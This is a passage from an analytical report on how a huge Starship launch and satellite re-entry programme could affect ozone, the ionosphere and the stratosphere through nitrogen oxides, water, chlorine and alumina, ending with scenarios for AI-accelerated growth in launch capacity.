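| Nitrogen oxides from re-entry | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Nitrogen oxides from the climb | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nitrogen oxides from both | −1.4* | −1.1 |
| Water | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Water and unburned hydrogen | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| All emissions | −1.4* | −1.5 |

In WACCM, re-entry and the climb caused ozone losses of 0.1 and 0.5 when simulated separately but 1.4 together. Much of this mismatch is probably noise, because neither separate result was statistically significant. The WACCM results also don't show whether water by itself raises or lowers total ozone. NOCAR repeats the same weather every year, so its separate results add up closely to the combined one. In NOCAR, nitrogen oxides cause about three quarters of the loss. This consistency doesn't make NOCAR more accurate, because it leaves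 out real variation in the winds.

In NOCAR, a tonne of nitrogen oxides from the climb destroyed about five times as much ozone as a tonne from re-entry. The Shuttle produced most of its re-entry nitrogen oxides around 68 km up, in the mesosphere. Sunlight breaks nitric oxide apart there, so only some of it sinks to the ozone layer. The altitude at which a returning object slows down may therefore affect ozone loss as much as its mass does.

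### Starship's water and nitrogen oxides

The reference flight releases about 4.6 tonnes of water into the stratosphere per tonne of cargo, compared with 27 for Skylon. It burns about 1,540 tonnes of propellant between 19.5 and 100 km, which makes roughly 690 tonnes of water. SpaceX's plan to lift a million tonnes a year would therefore add about 4.6 million tonnes of water a year. This would raise the total amount of water in the stratosphere by about 1%, if each tonne has the same effect as in the Skylon simulation. If all the water released above 100 km also sank into the stratosphere, the increase would be about 2.5%.

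Water would become a serious problem at a million reference flights a year. By the same scaling, the water released below 100 km would nearly triple the amount in the stratosphere and cause a forcing of about 0.5 watts per square metre. Those flights would lift 150 million tonnes a year, so water limits launches much less tightly than soot does under the usual assumptions about methane engines.

The main initial uncertainty in the nitrogen oxide estimate is the mass of the returning ship. *How much did SpaceX's Starship Flight 7 explosion pollute the atmosphere?* gives the upper stage's mass as about 85 tonnes without propellant, while the reference flight here uses a round figure of 150 tonnes. The 17.5% rule gives 15 tonnes of nitrogen oxides per return for the lighter ship and 26 for the heavier one. Including the uncertainty in the Shuttle estimate widens the range to 10–34 tonnes, and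 landing propellant would add a little more. This estimate leaves out the booster because it returns at only about 2 km per second, with roughly 7% of the ship's energy per kilogram.

If each return produces 26 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, lifting a million tonnes to orbit each year would produce 175,000 tonnes a year. That is about three times what meteors produce, by the estimate Larson and colleagues use.

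The Goddard soot study does not include nitrogen oxides from re-entry. Tsigaridis and colleagues counted only emissions from propellant burned on the way up, and their model stops at about 65 km, just below the altitude where the Shuttle made the most nitric oxide. Their finding that nitrogen oxides had little effect therefore applies only to launches. If each of their 10,000 rockets had returned an 80-tonne upper stage, re-entry would have added about 140,000 tonnes, doubling the total.

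### A much higher estimate from 2026

Vliex, van 't Hoff and Dedoussi (2026), in *The Role of Propellant Type, Re-Entry, and Plume Reactions*, simulated 186 launches and 472 re-entering objects from 2022. They found an ozone loss of 0.086 Dobson units, or about 0.03%, and attributed 88% of it to nitrogen oxides from re-entry. The emissions were also small, at 2,900 tonnes. Per tonne, the re-entry emissions destroyed about 36 times as much ozone as they did in Larson and colleagues' NOCAR simulation, and about 250 times as much as in WACCM.

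Ryan and colleagues studied the launches and re-entries of 2019 and found that nitrogen oxides contributed as much to ozone loss as chlorine from solid fuel did. Vliex and colleagues' comparison with that study suggests that its ozone loss per tonne of nitrogen oxides was roughly ten times NOCAR's.

The next table applies these results to the 150-tonne returning ship. It counts only nitrogen oxides from the ship and assumes that ozone loss grows in proportion to emissions.

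| Basis for ozone loss | Loss per 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, Dobson units | Loss from lifting a million tonnes a year | Mass lifted for a 1% ozone loss, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larson and colleagues, NOCAR | 0.07 | 0.04% | 24 million |
| Ryan and colleagues | About 0.8 | 0.5% | 2 million |
| Vliex and colleagues | 2.6 | 1.5% | 660,000 |

Altitude probably explains much of the disagreement. Vliex and colleagues place 73% of the nitrogen oxides between 40 and 60 km, close to the ozone that these gases destroy, while Ryan and colleagues place 95% above 60 km. Most of the mass in the 2026 study came from discarded rocket stages that burned up. A Starship enters belly first and, like the Shuttle, slows high in the atmosphere, so the emissions profile that Larson and colleagues used suits it better. Both newer studies also used GEOS-Chem, a model that stops at 80 km and, in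 the version Ryan and colleagues describe, simplifies mesospheric chemistry.

The 2026 study's totals are also inconsistent. Re-entry added 12,200 tonnes of nitrogen oxides to the stratosphere after two simulated years, but emissions of 2,900 tonnes a year would supply only 5,800 tonnes. Measuring the gas as nitrogen dioxide, which is about 50% heavier than nitric oxide, would close only part of the gap, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. Halving the study's estimate of ozone loss would still leave it far above Larson and colleagues' estimate, but the lower end of the table looks more likely for returning ships.

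This casts doubt on The Space Review's prediction that nitrogen oxides would be the main atmospheric problem at 10,000 Starship flights a year. At that rate, returning ships would produce about 260,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, enough to remove between 0.2 and 7 Dobson units of ozone. Soot would remove more than 13 Dobson units if methane engines emit as much of it as the Goddard study assumed. The prediction could be right only if the engines emit much less soot.

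### Satellites that burn up

Satellites in low orbit eventually come down too. If SpaceX launched a million tonnes of them a year and burned them all up at the end of their lives, about a million tonnes a year would re-enter. The returning ships would add about another million tonnes, since each weighs about as much as its cargo.

The satellites could still produce more nitrogen oxides than the ships, because researchers assume that objects that burn up produce more relative to their mass. Barker, Marais and McDowell assume nitrogen oxides equal to 40% of the object's mass, while Ryan and colleagues and Vliex and colleagues assume 100%. The higher figure is hard to justify because it matches the ratio that Larson and colleagues use for meteors, which hit the atmosphere much faster than anything falling from low orbit.

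These percentages imply 400,000 to a million tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year from satellites, on top of 175,000 from ships. At NOCAR's rate of ozone loss, the total would remove 0.4 to 0.8 Dobson units. At the rate in the 2026 study, it would remove 15 to 30 units, or 5–10% of all ozone, but this estimate multiplies a result for 2,900 tonnes by several hundred.

Scaling that far can give absurd answers. Vliex and colleagues found that water from rockets slightly cools the planet, by 1.4 thousandths of a watt per square metre, whereas Larson and colleagues found that it has a warming effect. Scaling the cooling up to Skylon's 40 million tonnes of water a year would give nearly 3 watts per square metre, which would more than cancel the warming from all the carbon dioxide people have added.

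Measurements would help more than further scaling. Sharma (2024), in *Impact of Spaceflight on Earth's Atmosphere*, notes that no data exist on nitric oxide from vaporising debris, and proposes using aircraft to observe re-entries. The full research programme, which also covers launches, would cost $7–10 million a year for four or five years.

### Hydrogen instead of methane

Switching to hydrogen would remove soot from the exhaust, but re-entry would still produce nitrogen oxides, because these depend on the returning vehicle rather than its fuel. Vliex and colleagues found that hydrogen rockets cause very little ozone loss, about 0.0001 Dobson units per thousand tonnes of propellant, compared with 0.0027 for solid fuel.

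Hydrogen is difficult to use because it boils at −253 °C and liquid hydrogen is only about a sixth as dense as liquid methane. It therefore needs very large tanks, which are a particular drawback for boosters. ETH Zurich's *The new space age could thin the ozone layer* reports that only about 6% of launches use cryogenic fuels such as hydrogen, because they are complex to handle.

A reusable two-stage hydrogen rocket might need about half as much propellant as the reference flight, roughly 330 tonnes of hydrogen and 2,000 tonnes of oxygen for 150 tonnes of cargo. Thirty flights a day would use 3.6 million tonnes of liquid hydrogen a year, many times what the world can now liquefy. Making and liquefying the hydrogen with electricity would take about 20,000 megawatt-hours per flight, a third less than making synthetic methane but several times what natural gas requires. Switching to hydrogen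 is therefore a realistic way to avoid a limit set by soot, but it would require new rockets, new launch pads and a new fuel industry.

### The solar power satellites of the 1970s

From 1977 to 1980, four decades before SpaceX proposed its computing satellites, the US Department of Energy and NASA assessed a plan for solar power satellites that would have needed a similar launch programme. The reference design had 60 satellites, each supplying 5 gigawatts and weighing 35,000 to 50,000 tonnes. That is 7–10 kg per kilowatt, close to SpaceX's current target.

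Scientists already knew that re-entry mattered. *Environmental impacts of the satellite power system (SPS) on the middle atmosphere*, a paper on satellites the government never built, lists nitric oxide formed during re-entry among the pollutants studied, along with water, hydrogen and carbon dioxide from the exhaust. The National Research Council's *Electric Power From Orbit* (1981) records that the National Science Foundation asked for an outside review to find gaps in the government's assessment of the satellites, including its treatment of environmental effects.

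The assessment's most distinctive finding concerned the ionosphere, the part of the upper atmosphere where sunlight knocks electrons off atoms. These free electrons bend and reflect radio waves. In 1973, the Saturn V that launched the Skylab space station burned its second stage for an unusually long time while passing through this region. The Department of Energy (DOE) reported that the exhaust removed a large share of the electrons from an area 2,000 km wide for several hours. Scientists discovered the effect by accident, then reproduced it on a smaller scale in 1977 by deliberately releasing chemicals.

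Exhaust has this effect because electrons recombine slowly with the single oxygen atoms that carry most of the positive charge at that height. Water and hydrogen molecules from the exhaust pick up this charge and then recombine with electrons far more quickly. The hole closes once sunlight has freed enough new electrons. A second volume of the DOE assessment warned that the planned heavy launchers could cause larger reductions than the Skylab launch did.

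Such holes can disturb shortwave radio and satellite navigation. Ross and Toohey noted in Eos in 2019 that the effects of single launches pass quickly, but at some launch rate the plumes would be present everywhere in the upper atmosphere. At 30 flights a day, holes that lasted several hours would overlap. Starship should do less damage per tonne of exhaust than the Saturn V did, because it shuts down its main engines at around 150 km, below the densest part of the ionosphere. Nobody has simulated the combined effect of thousands of such flights a year.

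## Aluminium oxide from solid boosters and burning satellites

Solid-fuel boosters and burning satellites both put alumina into the stratosphere, and the boosters also emit chlorine. A very large launch industry could do without solid boosters, as Starship does, but satellites are harder to avoid. A million computing satellites weighing 1.2 tonnes each and lasting five years would send 240,000 tonnes of hardware into the atmosphere each year, about 23 times the mass of meteoric material that enters it.

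### Chlorine from solid fuel

Solid boosters burn powdered aluminium with ammonium perchlorate, a salt that supplies the oxygen. They are simple, reliable and easy to store, as Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of rocket-emitted chlorine on stratospheric ozone*, explain, but nobody can shut one off after ignition. A typical mixture is about 16% aluminium and 70% perchlorate by mass, so a tonne of it produces about 300 kg of alumina and a little over 200 kg of hydrogen chloride. Reactions in the stratosphere free the chlorine, which then destroys ozone:

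Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Like nitric oxide, chlorine is not used up, and a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Revell, Bannister and colleagues (2025), in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, simulated the exhaust of a much busier launch industry in 2030. They kept the 2019 mix of rockets but raised launches at each of 17 sites to one a week (884 a year in total) or one every three days (2,040 a year). As in the Goddard study, their climate model repeated a single year, and they used 25 years of results.

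| | 884 launches a year | 2,040 launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, tonnes a year | 4,050 | 10,130 |
| Soot, tonnes a year | 1,700 | 4,250 |
| Fine alumina, tonnes a year | 1,160 | 2,910 |
| Change in ozone between 60°S and 60°N | −0.17% | −0.29% |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.48% to +0.13% | −0.54% to −0.04% |

In the larger scenario, Antarctic ozone also fell by 3.9% in spring, but the confidence interval runs from a 9.4% loss to a 1.6% gain. The model's natural variation could have produced both this result and the 0.17% loss in the smaller scenario. The 0.29% loss is statistically significant. It would cancel roughly ten years of recovery, since ozone at these latitudes recovered by only about 0.3% per decade from 1996 to 2020.

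### How much of the loss comes from chlorine

Revell and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to chlorine and soot but do not divide the global figure between them. Li and colleagues simulated chlorine alone, which makes a rough division possible. They forced their model to follow recorded weather, so winds were nearly the same with and without rocket chlorine, and small chemical effects were easier to detect. In their simulations, emissions of 5,000 tonnes of chlorine a year reduced near-global ozone by 0.04%, and 26,000 tonnes reduced it by 0.23%.

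By interpolation, the 10,130 tonnes of chlorine in Revell's larger scenario would cause a global loss of about 0.09%. That is nearly a third of the scenario's total loss of 0.29%, which leaves about 0.2% for soot. The Goddard simulations of methane rockets imply that the same amount of soot would cause a slightly larger loss of 0.3%. So chlorine probably causes between a quarter and a third of the global loss, and soot causes most of the rest.

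Chlorine matters more near the poles, where ice clouds help to activate it. In Li and colleagues' simulation with 26,000 tonnes a year, the Antarctic lost 3 Dobson units in October. The Arctic generally lost up to 2 units in April, but more than 8 in unusually cold years. Scaling the emissions down to 10,130 tonnes gives an Antarctic loss of a little over 1 unit, or about 0.6% of a typical October column of 200 units. This lower figure is another reason to treat Revell's 3.9% with caution, although Li's method can't show how soot would change the polar winds.

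A fleet without solid boosters would therefore avoid the chlorine but still cause most of the global ozone loss, unless its engines were also cleaner. SpaceX's rockets already fly without solid boosters, and Falcon 9 accounted for half of the world's launches in 2025, so scaling up the 2019 launch mix probably overstates the chlorine from each future launch.

The study also leaves out Starship-class rockets, nitrogen oxides from re-entry and alumina from burning satellites, all of which would make the loss larger. For this reason, Revell calls the result a "lower limit" in Universe Today's *How Ten Times More Rocket Launches a Year Could Impact the Ozone* (2025). On the usual assumptions about methane engines, 370 to 550 reference flights would emit as much soot as all 2,040 launches in the larger scenario. The model also uses soot particles 240 nanometres across, while Fischer and colleagues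 put rocket soot at about 40 nanometres. Earlier simulations found that much smaller particles cause considerably more heating and ozone loss, though real soot clumps together, which reduces the difference.

Solid fuel would be a poor choice for lifting large masses. Vliex and colleagues found that it destroys more ozone per tonne of payload than any other propellant they studied, at 0.048 Dobson units per thousand tonnes. At that rate, lifting 65,000 tonnes a year would remove 1% of the world's ozone. SpaceX's million tonnes would remove about 15%, if the loss stayed proportional to payload over such a large range.

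### How a satellite turns into alumina

A satellite falling from low orbit starts to break up at an altitude of about 80 km. Aluminium melts at 660 °C, so the hot air flowing past strips it away as droplets and vapour, which react with oxygen:

4Al + 3O₂ → 2Al₂O₃

A tonne of aluminium can form up to 1.9 tonnes of alumina because of the added oxygen. The amount that stays in the air for long depends on particle size, because large droplets fall quickly.

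José Ferreira of the University of Southern California and colleagues calculated that a 250 kg satellite containing 75 kg of aluminium produces about 30 kg of alumina particles between 1 and 100 nanometres across, according to AGU's *Satellite “megaconstellations” may jeopardize recovery of ozone hole*. That is about a fifth of the alumina the metal could form. Most of the particles appear between 50 and 85 km up, and the researchers estimated that the particles could take up to 30 years to settle into the ozone layer.

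In other simulations, alumina descends much sooner. Maloney (2025), an atmospheric scientist who works with NOAA, told a European Space Agency meeting that it builds up between 10 and 30 km within one or two years of the first emissions. Winds probably explain the difference. Air in the mesosphere flows towards the winter pole and sinks there over a few months, carrying fine particles down far faster than they would settle through still air.

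### Spacecraft metal in stratospheric particles

In early 2023 a NASA research aircraft flew through the lower stratosphere over Alaska with an instrument that vaporises individual particles and identifies their contents. Daniel Murphy of NOAA and colleagues found aluminium and other spacecraft metals in about 10% of the sulphuric acid particles larger than 120 nanometres. Lithium was the first clue, according to Scientific American. Daniel Cziczo, a co-author, told the magazine that aircraft, rocket exhaust and metal smelting could not explain the results because they produce particles of different sizes and compositions.

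*Space Sustainability* reports that the team also found titanium, chromium, nickel and copper. Chromium, nickel and copper can speed up chemical reactions on particle surfaces, but scientists have hardly studied what these metals do in cold, dry air.

More metal re-enters each year now than at the time of those flights. From 2015 to 2020, just under 1,000 tonnes of hardware a year re-entered from orbit, and a projection put the 2025 total at 2,350 tonnes, according to New Space Economy. *Optical and Radar Observations of the February 2025 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Re-entry* (2026) gives 1,590 tonnes for 2024, including 360 tonnes of Falcon upper stages. Vliex and colleagues' figure for 2022 is higher, at 4,899 tonnes, because it includes rocket stages that fall back without reaching orbit. Those stages re-enter at lower speeds, and many do not burn up.

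Fully reusable rockets would remove one source of metal because their upper stages would land instead of burning up. Starship's hull is also stainless steel, so even a ship that burned up would release much less aluminium than an aluminium ship of the same size.

### What alumina does to temperature and ozone

The main simulation of alumina from satellites assumes 10,000 tonnes a year, about what Maloney and colleagues expect from a fleet of 60,000 satellites by 2040. NOAA's *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (2025) describes the results. In the simulation, 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes of alumina accumulated in the stratosphere outside the tropics, which implies that it stays there for two to four years on average. Temperatures in the upper atmosphere near the South Pole changed by up to 1.5 °C, and the polar vortex, the ring of winter winds around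 the pole, slowed by 10%.

(NOAA's article describes this as one satellite burning up every one to two days. In fact, a fleet of 60,000 with five-year lives would lose 33 a day.)

The slower vortex weakened the simulated Antarctic ozone hole, because the vortex normally traps very cold air in which ozone breaks down quickly. This does not mean that burning satellites would help the ozone layer, because *Modeling the atmospheric transport and possible radiative impact of alumina aerosols* (Maloney, Portmann and colleagues, 2025) leaves out reactions between metal particles and the surrounding gases.

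The most important of those reactions activates chlorine from old refrigerants, as polar ice clouds do. Most of that chlorine is in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which react together on a suitable surface:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Sunlight then splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. The alumina remains after the reaction, so it can keep activating chlorine until it leaves the stratosphere. Solid boosters would also add new chlorine for this reaction, even as the old refrigerants disappear.

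Laboratory data on this reaction are scarce. John Dykema, a Harvard physicist, says in the Salata Institute's *Burning satellites in the stratosphere* that the extra ozone loss could grow out of proportion to the amount of material. He suspects that changes in stratospheric circulation may matter even more, because they could shift storm tracks or climate zones.

Revell and colleagues ran one simulation in which the only addition was 18,320 tonnes of alumina a year from boosters, and saw little effect on ozone. They assumed that alumina activates chlorine as readily as the laboratory data allow, so the result is somewhat reassuring. They also cite a study by Sandro Vattioni and colleagues on using alumina to cool the planet, in which 5 million tonnes a year reduced ozone by 10%. If the loss scales in proportion, 18,320 tonnes would reduce ozone by 0.04%, which is too small to distinguish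 from natural variation in Revell's simulation. The lack of a visible effect at that level is therefore weak evidence about the effect of amounts ten or fifty times larger.

### A million satellites

If SpaceX's computing fleet were at full size and each satellite lasted five years, the company would have to dispose of about 200,000 satellites a year, or more than 260 every half day. SpaceX reported deorbiting 260 Starlink satellites in the six months between December 2025 and May 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026).

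The mass of each satellite is uncertain. Tom's Hardware gives 2,700 pounds (1.2 tonnes), which matches SpaceX's target of 10 kg per kilowatt. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports a length of 70–75 metres, and a spacecraft that size could have a mass of 7.5 tonnes. That would be 62.5 kg per kilowatt, about six times SpaceX's target, and replacements alone would require 10,000 reference flights a year.

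The table assumes that all the hardware burns up and that 30% of it is aluminium. Revell and colleagues estimate the natural supply of meteoric material at 28 ± 16 tonnes a day, or about 10,000 tonnes a year.

| Source | Mass burned up, tonnes a year | Multiple of meteoric material | Alumina at Ferreira's yield, tonnes a year | Alumina if all the aluminium oxidises, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
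| All objects from orbit in 2024 | 1,590 | 0.16 | 190 | 900 |
| A million satellites of 1.2 tonnes | 240,000 | 23 | 29,000 | 136,000 |
| SpaceX's goal of a million tonnes a year | 1,000,000 | 98 | 120,000 | 570,000 |
| A million satellites of 7.5 tonnes | 1,500,000 | 147 | 180,000 | 850,000 |

The comparison with meteors understates the change in chemistry, because meteors contain little aluminium and release only about 20 tonnes of alumina a year.

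Press figures of "hundreds of tons" of alumina a year are too low for a fleet of this size. Ferreira and colleagues estimated 360 tonnes a year for the constellations that companies were planning in 2024, which would have dropped about 3,000 tonnes of small satellites into the atmosphere annually. A million computing satellites would produce 80 times as much alumina, even assuming the lighter satellites and the same low yield.

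*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) similarly criticises Maloney's 10,000 tonnes as tiny beside Musk's goal of 1 million to 10 million tonnes a year. But Maloney's figure is for alumina and Musk's is for whole satellites, so a million tonnes of satellites would produce 12 to 57 times as much alumina as Maloney simulated, rather than 100 times.

At the upper end, Changemakr Asia's *A new space race could turn our atmosphere into a ‘crematorium’*, an article by scientists, estimates that a million satellites could leave a million tonnes of alumina in the upper atmosphere. At Ferreira's yield, the lighter satellites could leave that much only if their particles stayed up for about 30 years. With Maloney's particle lifetime of two to four years, the heavier satellites could still reach a million tonnes, but the lighter ones would leave between 60,000 and 540,000 tonnes.

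Scaling the ozone loss linearly from Vattioni's result gives 0.06% to 0.3% for the lighter satellites and 0.4% to 1.7% for the heavier ones. These estimates could easily be too low. Geoengineering studies typically use particles 400–500 nanometres across, and the same mass of 50-nanometre particles has at least eight times as much surface for reactions. Satellite particles will clump together on the way down, but nobody knows how much.

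Soot may also be a problem, because plastics and carbon fibre release it as they burn. If 1% of a million tonnes of satellites became soot, that would be 10,000 tonnes a year. According to the Goddard results, 16,000 tonnes is enough to reduce global ozone by 1%.

ChemistryViews describes an inventory of 43 elements that re-entering spacecraft release, including chlorine and bromine. Bromine destroys ozone about 60 times as effectively as chlorine, atom for atom, and many circuit boards contain it as a flame retardant. If bromine made up 0.1% of a million tonnes of satellites, their re-entry could raise stratospheric bromine by very roughly a tenth. SpaceX could prevent this by using bromine-free boards, which manufacturers already sell.

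### Complete burning or falling pieces

Satellite designers reduce the danger to people on the ground by choosing materials that burn up completely. Space Sustainability cites an argument by Ott and Bonnal that the same choices may leave more material in the atmosphere.

Relaxing them would be risky for a fleet this large. SpaceX told the FCC that either no piece of a satellite would hit the ground with more than 15 joules of energy, or the satellite's risk of causing a casualty would be below 1 in 10,000. If 200,000 satellites re-entered each year and only just met the second standard, they would be expected to cause 20 casualties a year. SpaceX would therefore have to make almost every satellite burn up, steer the rest into empty ocean, or send dead satellites somewhere else.

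### Sending dead satellites outward

SpaceX has proposed sending many of the satellites away from the Earth. Its filing of 29 May 2026 implies that about 40,000 satellites a year would definitely burn up, according to Ars Technica's *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026). Some or all of the other 160,000 would move outward to disposal orbits. These orbits would be more than 2,000 km up or around the Sun, according to SpaceX's technical filing, which lists reducing effects on the atmosphere as one reason for using them.

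If all 160,000 went outward, the mass burned up would fall by 80%, as would the nitrogen oxides from burning satellites. With the lighter satellites, 48,000 tonnes a year would still burn up, almost five times the natural supply of meteoric material. This would produce 6,000 to 27,000 tonnes of alumina, a range that includes the amount Maloney simulated.

Moving satellites from 800 km to just above 2,000 km would take little extra launch capacity. It requires a velocity change of about 0.57 km per second. Electric thrusters like Starlink's have an exhaust speed of about 25 km per second, so a 1.2-tonne satellite would use roughly 27 kg of propellant. For 160,000 satellites, that comes to 4,400 tonnes a year, or about 30 reference flights. Leaving the Earth altogether would take about 420 kg of propellant per satellite, or 445 flights a year.

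The main drawback of disposal orbits is that dead satellites would accumulate in them. Their total mass would grow by 192,000 tonnes a year, about four times the mass of everything launched since the space age began, and after a decade there would be 1.6 million of them. SpaceX says they would take more than 200 years to sink back to 2,000 km and that it would choose orbits with a low risk of collision. It also suggests someone could later recycle the hardware, which is possible, but the suggestion does not oblige anyone to do it.

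Some satellites would also fail before they could leave their orbits. SpaceX claims a disposal success rate above 99% for its existing satellites. At 99%, 1,600 of the 160,000 would be stranded each year. Dead satellites near the top of the approved altitude range, at about 1,000 km, could stay there for centuries.

### What the FCC accepted

The November licence leaves open where most of the satellites will go. Four of the six altitude bands that SpaceX proposed are above 600 km, and GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the company must still give the FCC a debris plan for them. The FCC has also deferred its decision on disposal orbits, so the only disposal method it has accepted so far is burning satellites up on re-entry, which puts metal into the atmosphere.

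The FCC did not weigh the atmospheric effects of that method because it ruled them outside its jurisdiction, according to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. Tom's Hardware reports that the agency has also proposed excluding space operations from environmental review, arguing that their effects occur entirely outside the United States. That reasoning fits a satellite in orbit, but when a satellite burns up, its alumina spreads through the stratosphere above every country, including the US.

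Pultarova (2026), in *Pollution and collision risks*, reports that opponents in the US and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the licence. For exhaust, Revell and colleagues suggest that regulators cap total pollution and let operators trade permits. They prefer a cap to a fee because launch companies might pay the fee and pass on the cost. The same approach could cover satellites, with each operator needing permits for the mass it burns up.

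### Returned mass and launched mass

Such a cap would apply to tonnes coming down, which can differ greatly from tonnes going up. Soot depends on every launch, wherever the cargo ends up. Alumina from satellites depends on the share of the cargo that later burns:

mass that can be lifted = mass that can burn up / share of cargo that burns up

Scaling Vattioni's result down to a 1% ozone loss gives 500,000 tonnes of alumina a year. The table converts that to satellites and counts 50-nanometre particles as eight times as harmful per tonne as the larger ones.

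| Assumption about alumina | Mass burned up for a 1% ozone loss, tonnes a year | Mass lifted if a fifth of it burns up, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira's yield, large particles | 4.2 million | 21 million |
| All aluminium oxidises, large particles | 880,000 | 4.4 million |
| Ferreira's yield, small particles | 520,000 | 2.6 million |
| All aluminium oxidises, small particles | 110,000 | 550,000 |

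The range is almost fortyfold, so alumina could limit SpaceX's plan or hardly affect it. But an operator has more control over this limit than over most others. Cargo bound for the Moon or Mars never burns up in the Earth's atmosphere. For a fleet of a given size, making satellites last ten years instead of five halves the mass that re-enters each year. Crews or robots could also replace old chips in orbit and keep the panels and radiators in use for longer. Designers could use less aluminium, though the substitutes would need testing too.

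The damage would come years after the launches. Satellites launched in 2028 would mostly re-enter around 2033. SpaceX has offered to start slowly and measure the effects, but those measurements would show little about alumina during the first five years unless the company deliberately burned up some satellites early and scientists sampled the particles they left.

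## How much faster an AI-run industry could expand launch capacity

How soon these limits matter, and how much warning people get, depends on how fast launches increase. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change society, sets out two scenarios for Starship in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). SpaceX makes about 1,095 flights in 2031 in the slow scenario and more than 10,000 in 2028 in the fast one.

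### Forethought's two scenarios

| | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Starship becomes rapidly reusable | Mid-2030 | 2027 |
| Factories | 3 | 4 |
| Range considered for each factory's output | 1–10 ships every two months | 1–20 ships a month |
| Ships built | 18 by 2031 | At least 48 by early 2028 |
| Turnaround | 6 days | 1 day |
| Flights a year | About 1,095 | More than 10,000 |
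| Mass lifted at 150 tonnes per flight | 164,000 tonnes a year | 1.5 million tonnes a year |
| Computing power in orbit | About 4 gigawatts in 2031 | Up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

The slow total is 18 × 365 / 6. In the fast scenario, 48 ships flying daily would make 17,520 flights a year, so the total of 10,000 allows for some delays and longer stays in orbit.

The fleet sizes match the bottom of Forethought's ranges for factory output. Three factories that each build a ship every two months produce 18 a year, and four that each build one a month produce 48. At the top of the ranges, output would be 180 and 960 ships a year. A fleet of 960 ships flying daily could make about 350,000 flights a year, so pads, propellant and permits would probably limit launches before factories did.

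However, the scenarios don't account for ships wearing out. Each ship would fly 61 times a year in the slow scenario and about 200 times in the fast one, but Forethought's cost estimates assume a ship lasts about 10 flights in the middle case and 25 in the optimistic one. At 25 flights per ship, SpaceX would wear out 44 ships a year in the slow scenario and 400 in the fast one. It would need either much more durable ships or factories that build many more ships than Forethought's minimum.

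In the fast scenario, Starship deploys Starlink satellites in 2026, and it actually did so that November. The next milestone, rapid reuse in 2027, is much harder.

### What automation would change

Both scenarios assume no transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. If AI and robots did most design, construction and manufacturing, SpaceX could build factories faster. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a new factory takes as little as 6–9 months in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Human crews took Tesla's Shanghai plant from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months, so a large part of the Western delay isn't physical. Robots working around the clock could plausibly cut construction to 3–6 months, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a post on automated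 growth.

Robots could also inspect and repair ships between flights, but the length of each flight limits how much this would help. With a day on the ground between 22.5-hour flights like November's, a ship can fly 188 times a year. Nearly perfect robots that cut the ground time to an hour would only about double that, to 373. Boosters would benefit more because they return within minutes.

AI could probably speed up work on the heat shield, which Musk has called the biggest remaining problem for Starship. Engineers would still have to fly each new design and see how it wears.

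Launch approvals are the constraint that AI would change least. AI could draft an environmental study in a day, but public comment periods, court cases and negotiations with other countries would still take time. Forethought says the number of approved launches would have to rise at least 35-fold from the present 145 a year for orbital computing to become a substantial share of total computing. It thinks regulators are more likely than not to allow this, partly because the current US administration favours commercial space.

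### How fast an automated economy could double

Today, a company that doubles its machines also needs more workers to run them. If robots could do that work, factories could build the robots too, and growth would depend on how fast machines could produce more machines.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, argues that the number of robots could double within months even if the robots' earnings had to cover the cost of replacing them. Outside investment would speed this up. The paper uses fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, as a guide to the highest possible rate. It doesn't predict that industry will grow this fast, and notes that industry, unlike fruit flies, needs planning permission.

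Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more cautious estimate using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace human labour and that production methods stay as they were in 2017. If the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double roughly every year. If people consumed half of that output, doubling would take 20 months. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years even with full reinvestment.

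The cost of robots hardly affects the result. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The time needed to produce factories, power stations and heavy machinery limits growth.

Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that energy output would take about four years to double after full automation, and the next doubling about half as long. Machinery and metal production could double within months. Rocket factories could therefore expand sooner than the power supply for propellant plants.

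*The AI industrial explosion part 3* shortens the doubling time to 4–8 months by removing offices, copying the best factories and using cheaper, less durable equipment. At that pace, construction delays matter much more. If equipment produces new equipment at rate r, but each new unit takes τ years to enter service, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = r × e^(−gτ)

Suppose equipment makes twice its own value in new equipment each year. The economy doubles in 4.2 months if new equipment starts working immediately, and in 7.3 months if there is a six-month delay. With that delay, making the equipment twice as productive reduces the doubling time only to 4.9 months, instead of halving it. Some delays are physical, such as waiting for concrete to harden and furnace linings to cure.

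The three posts and Binder's article use the same method, so their agreement isn't independent support. But the economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, even if people still did all the research.

### Objections to explosive growth

Many economists expect a much smaller speedup. Jones and Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that "weak links" would hold growth back. When production needs many tasks, the slow tasks still done by people limit total output, however cheap the others become. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links.

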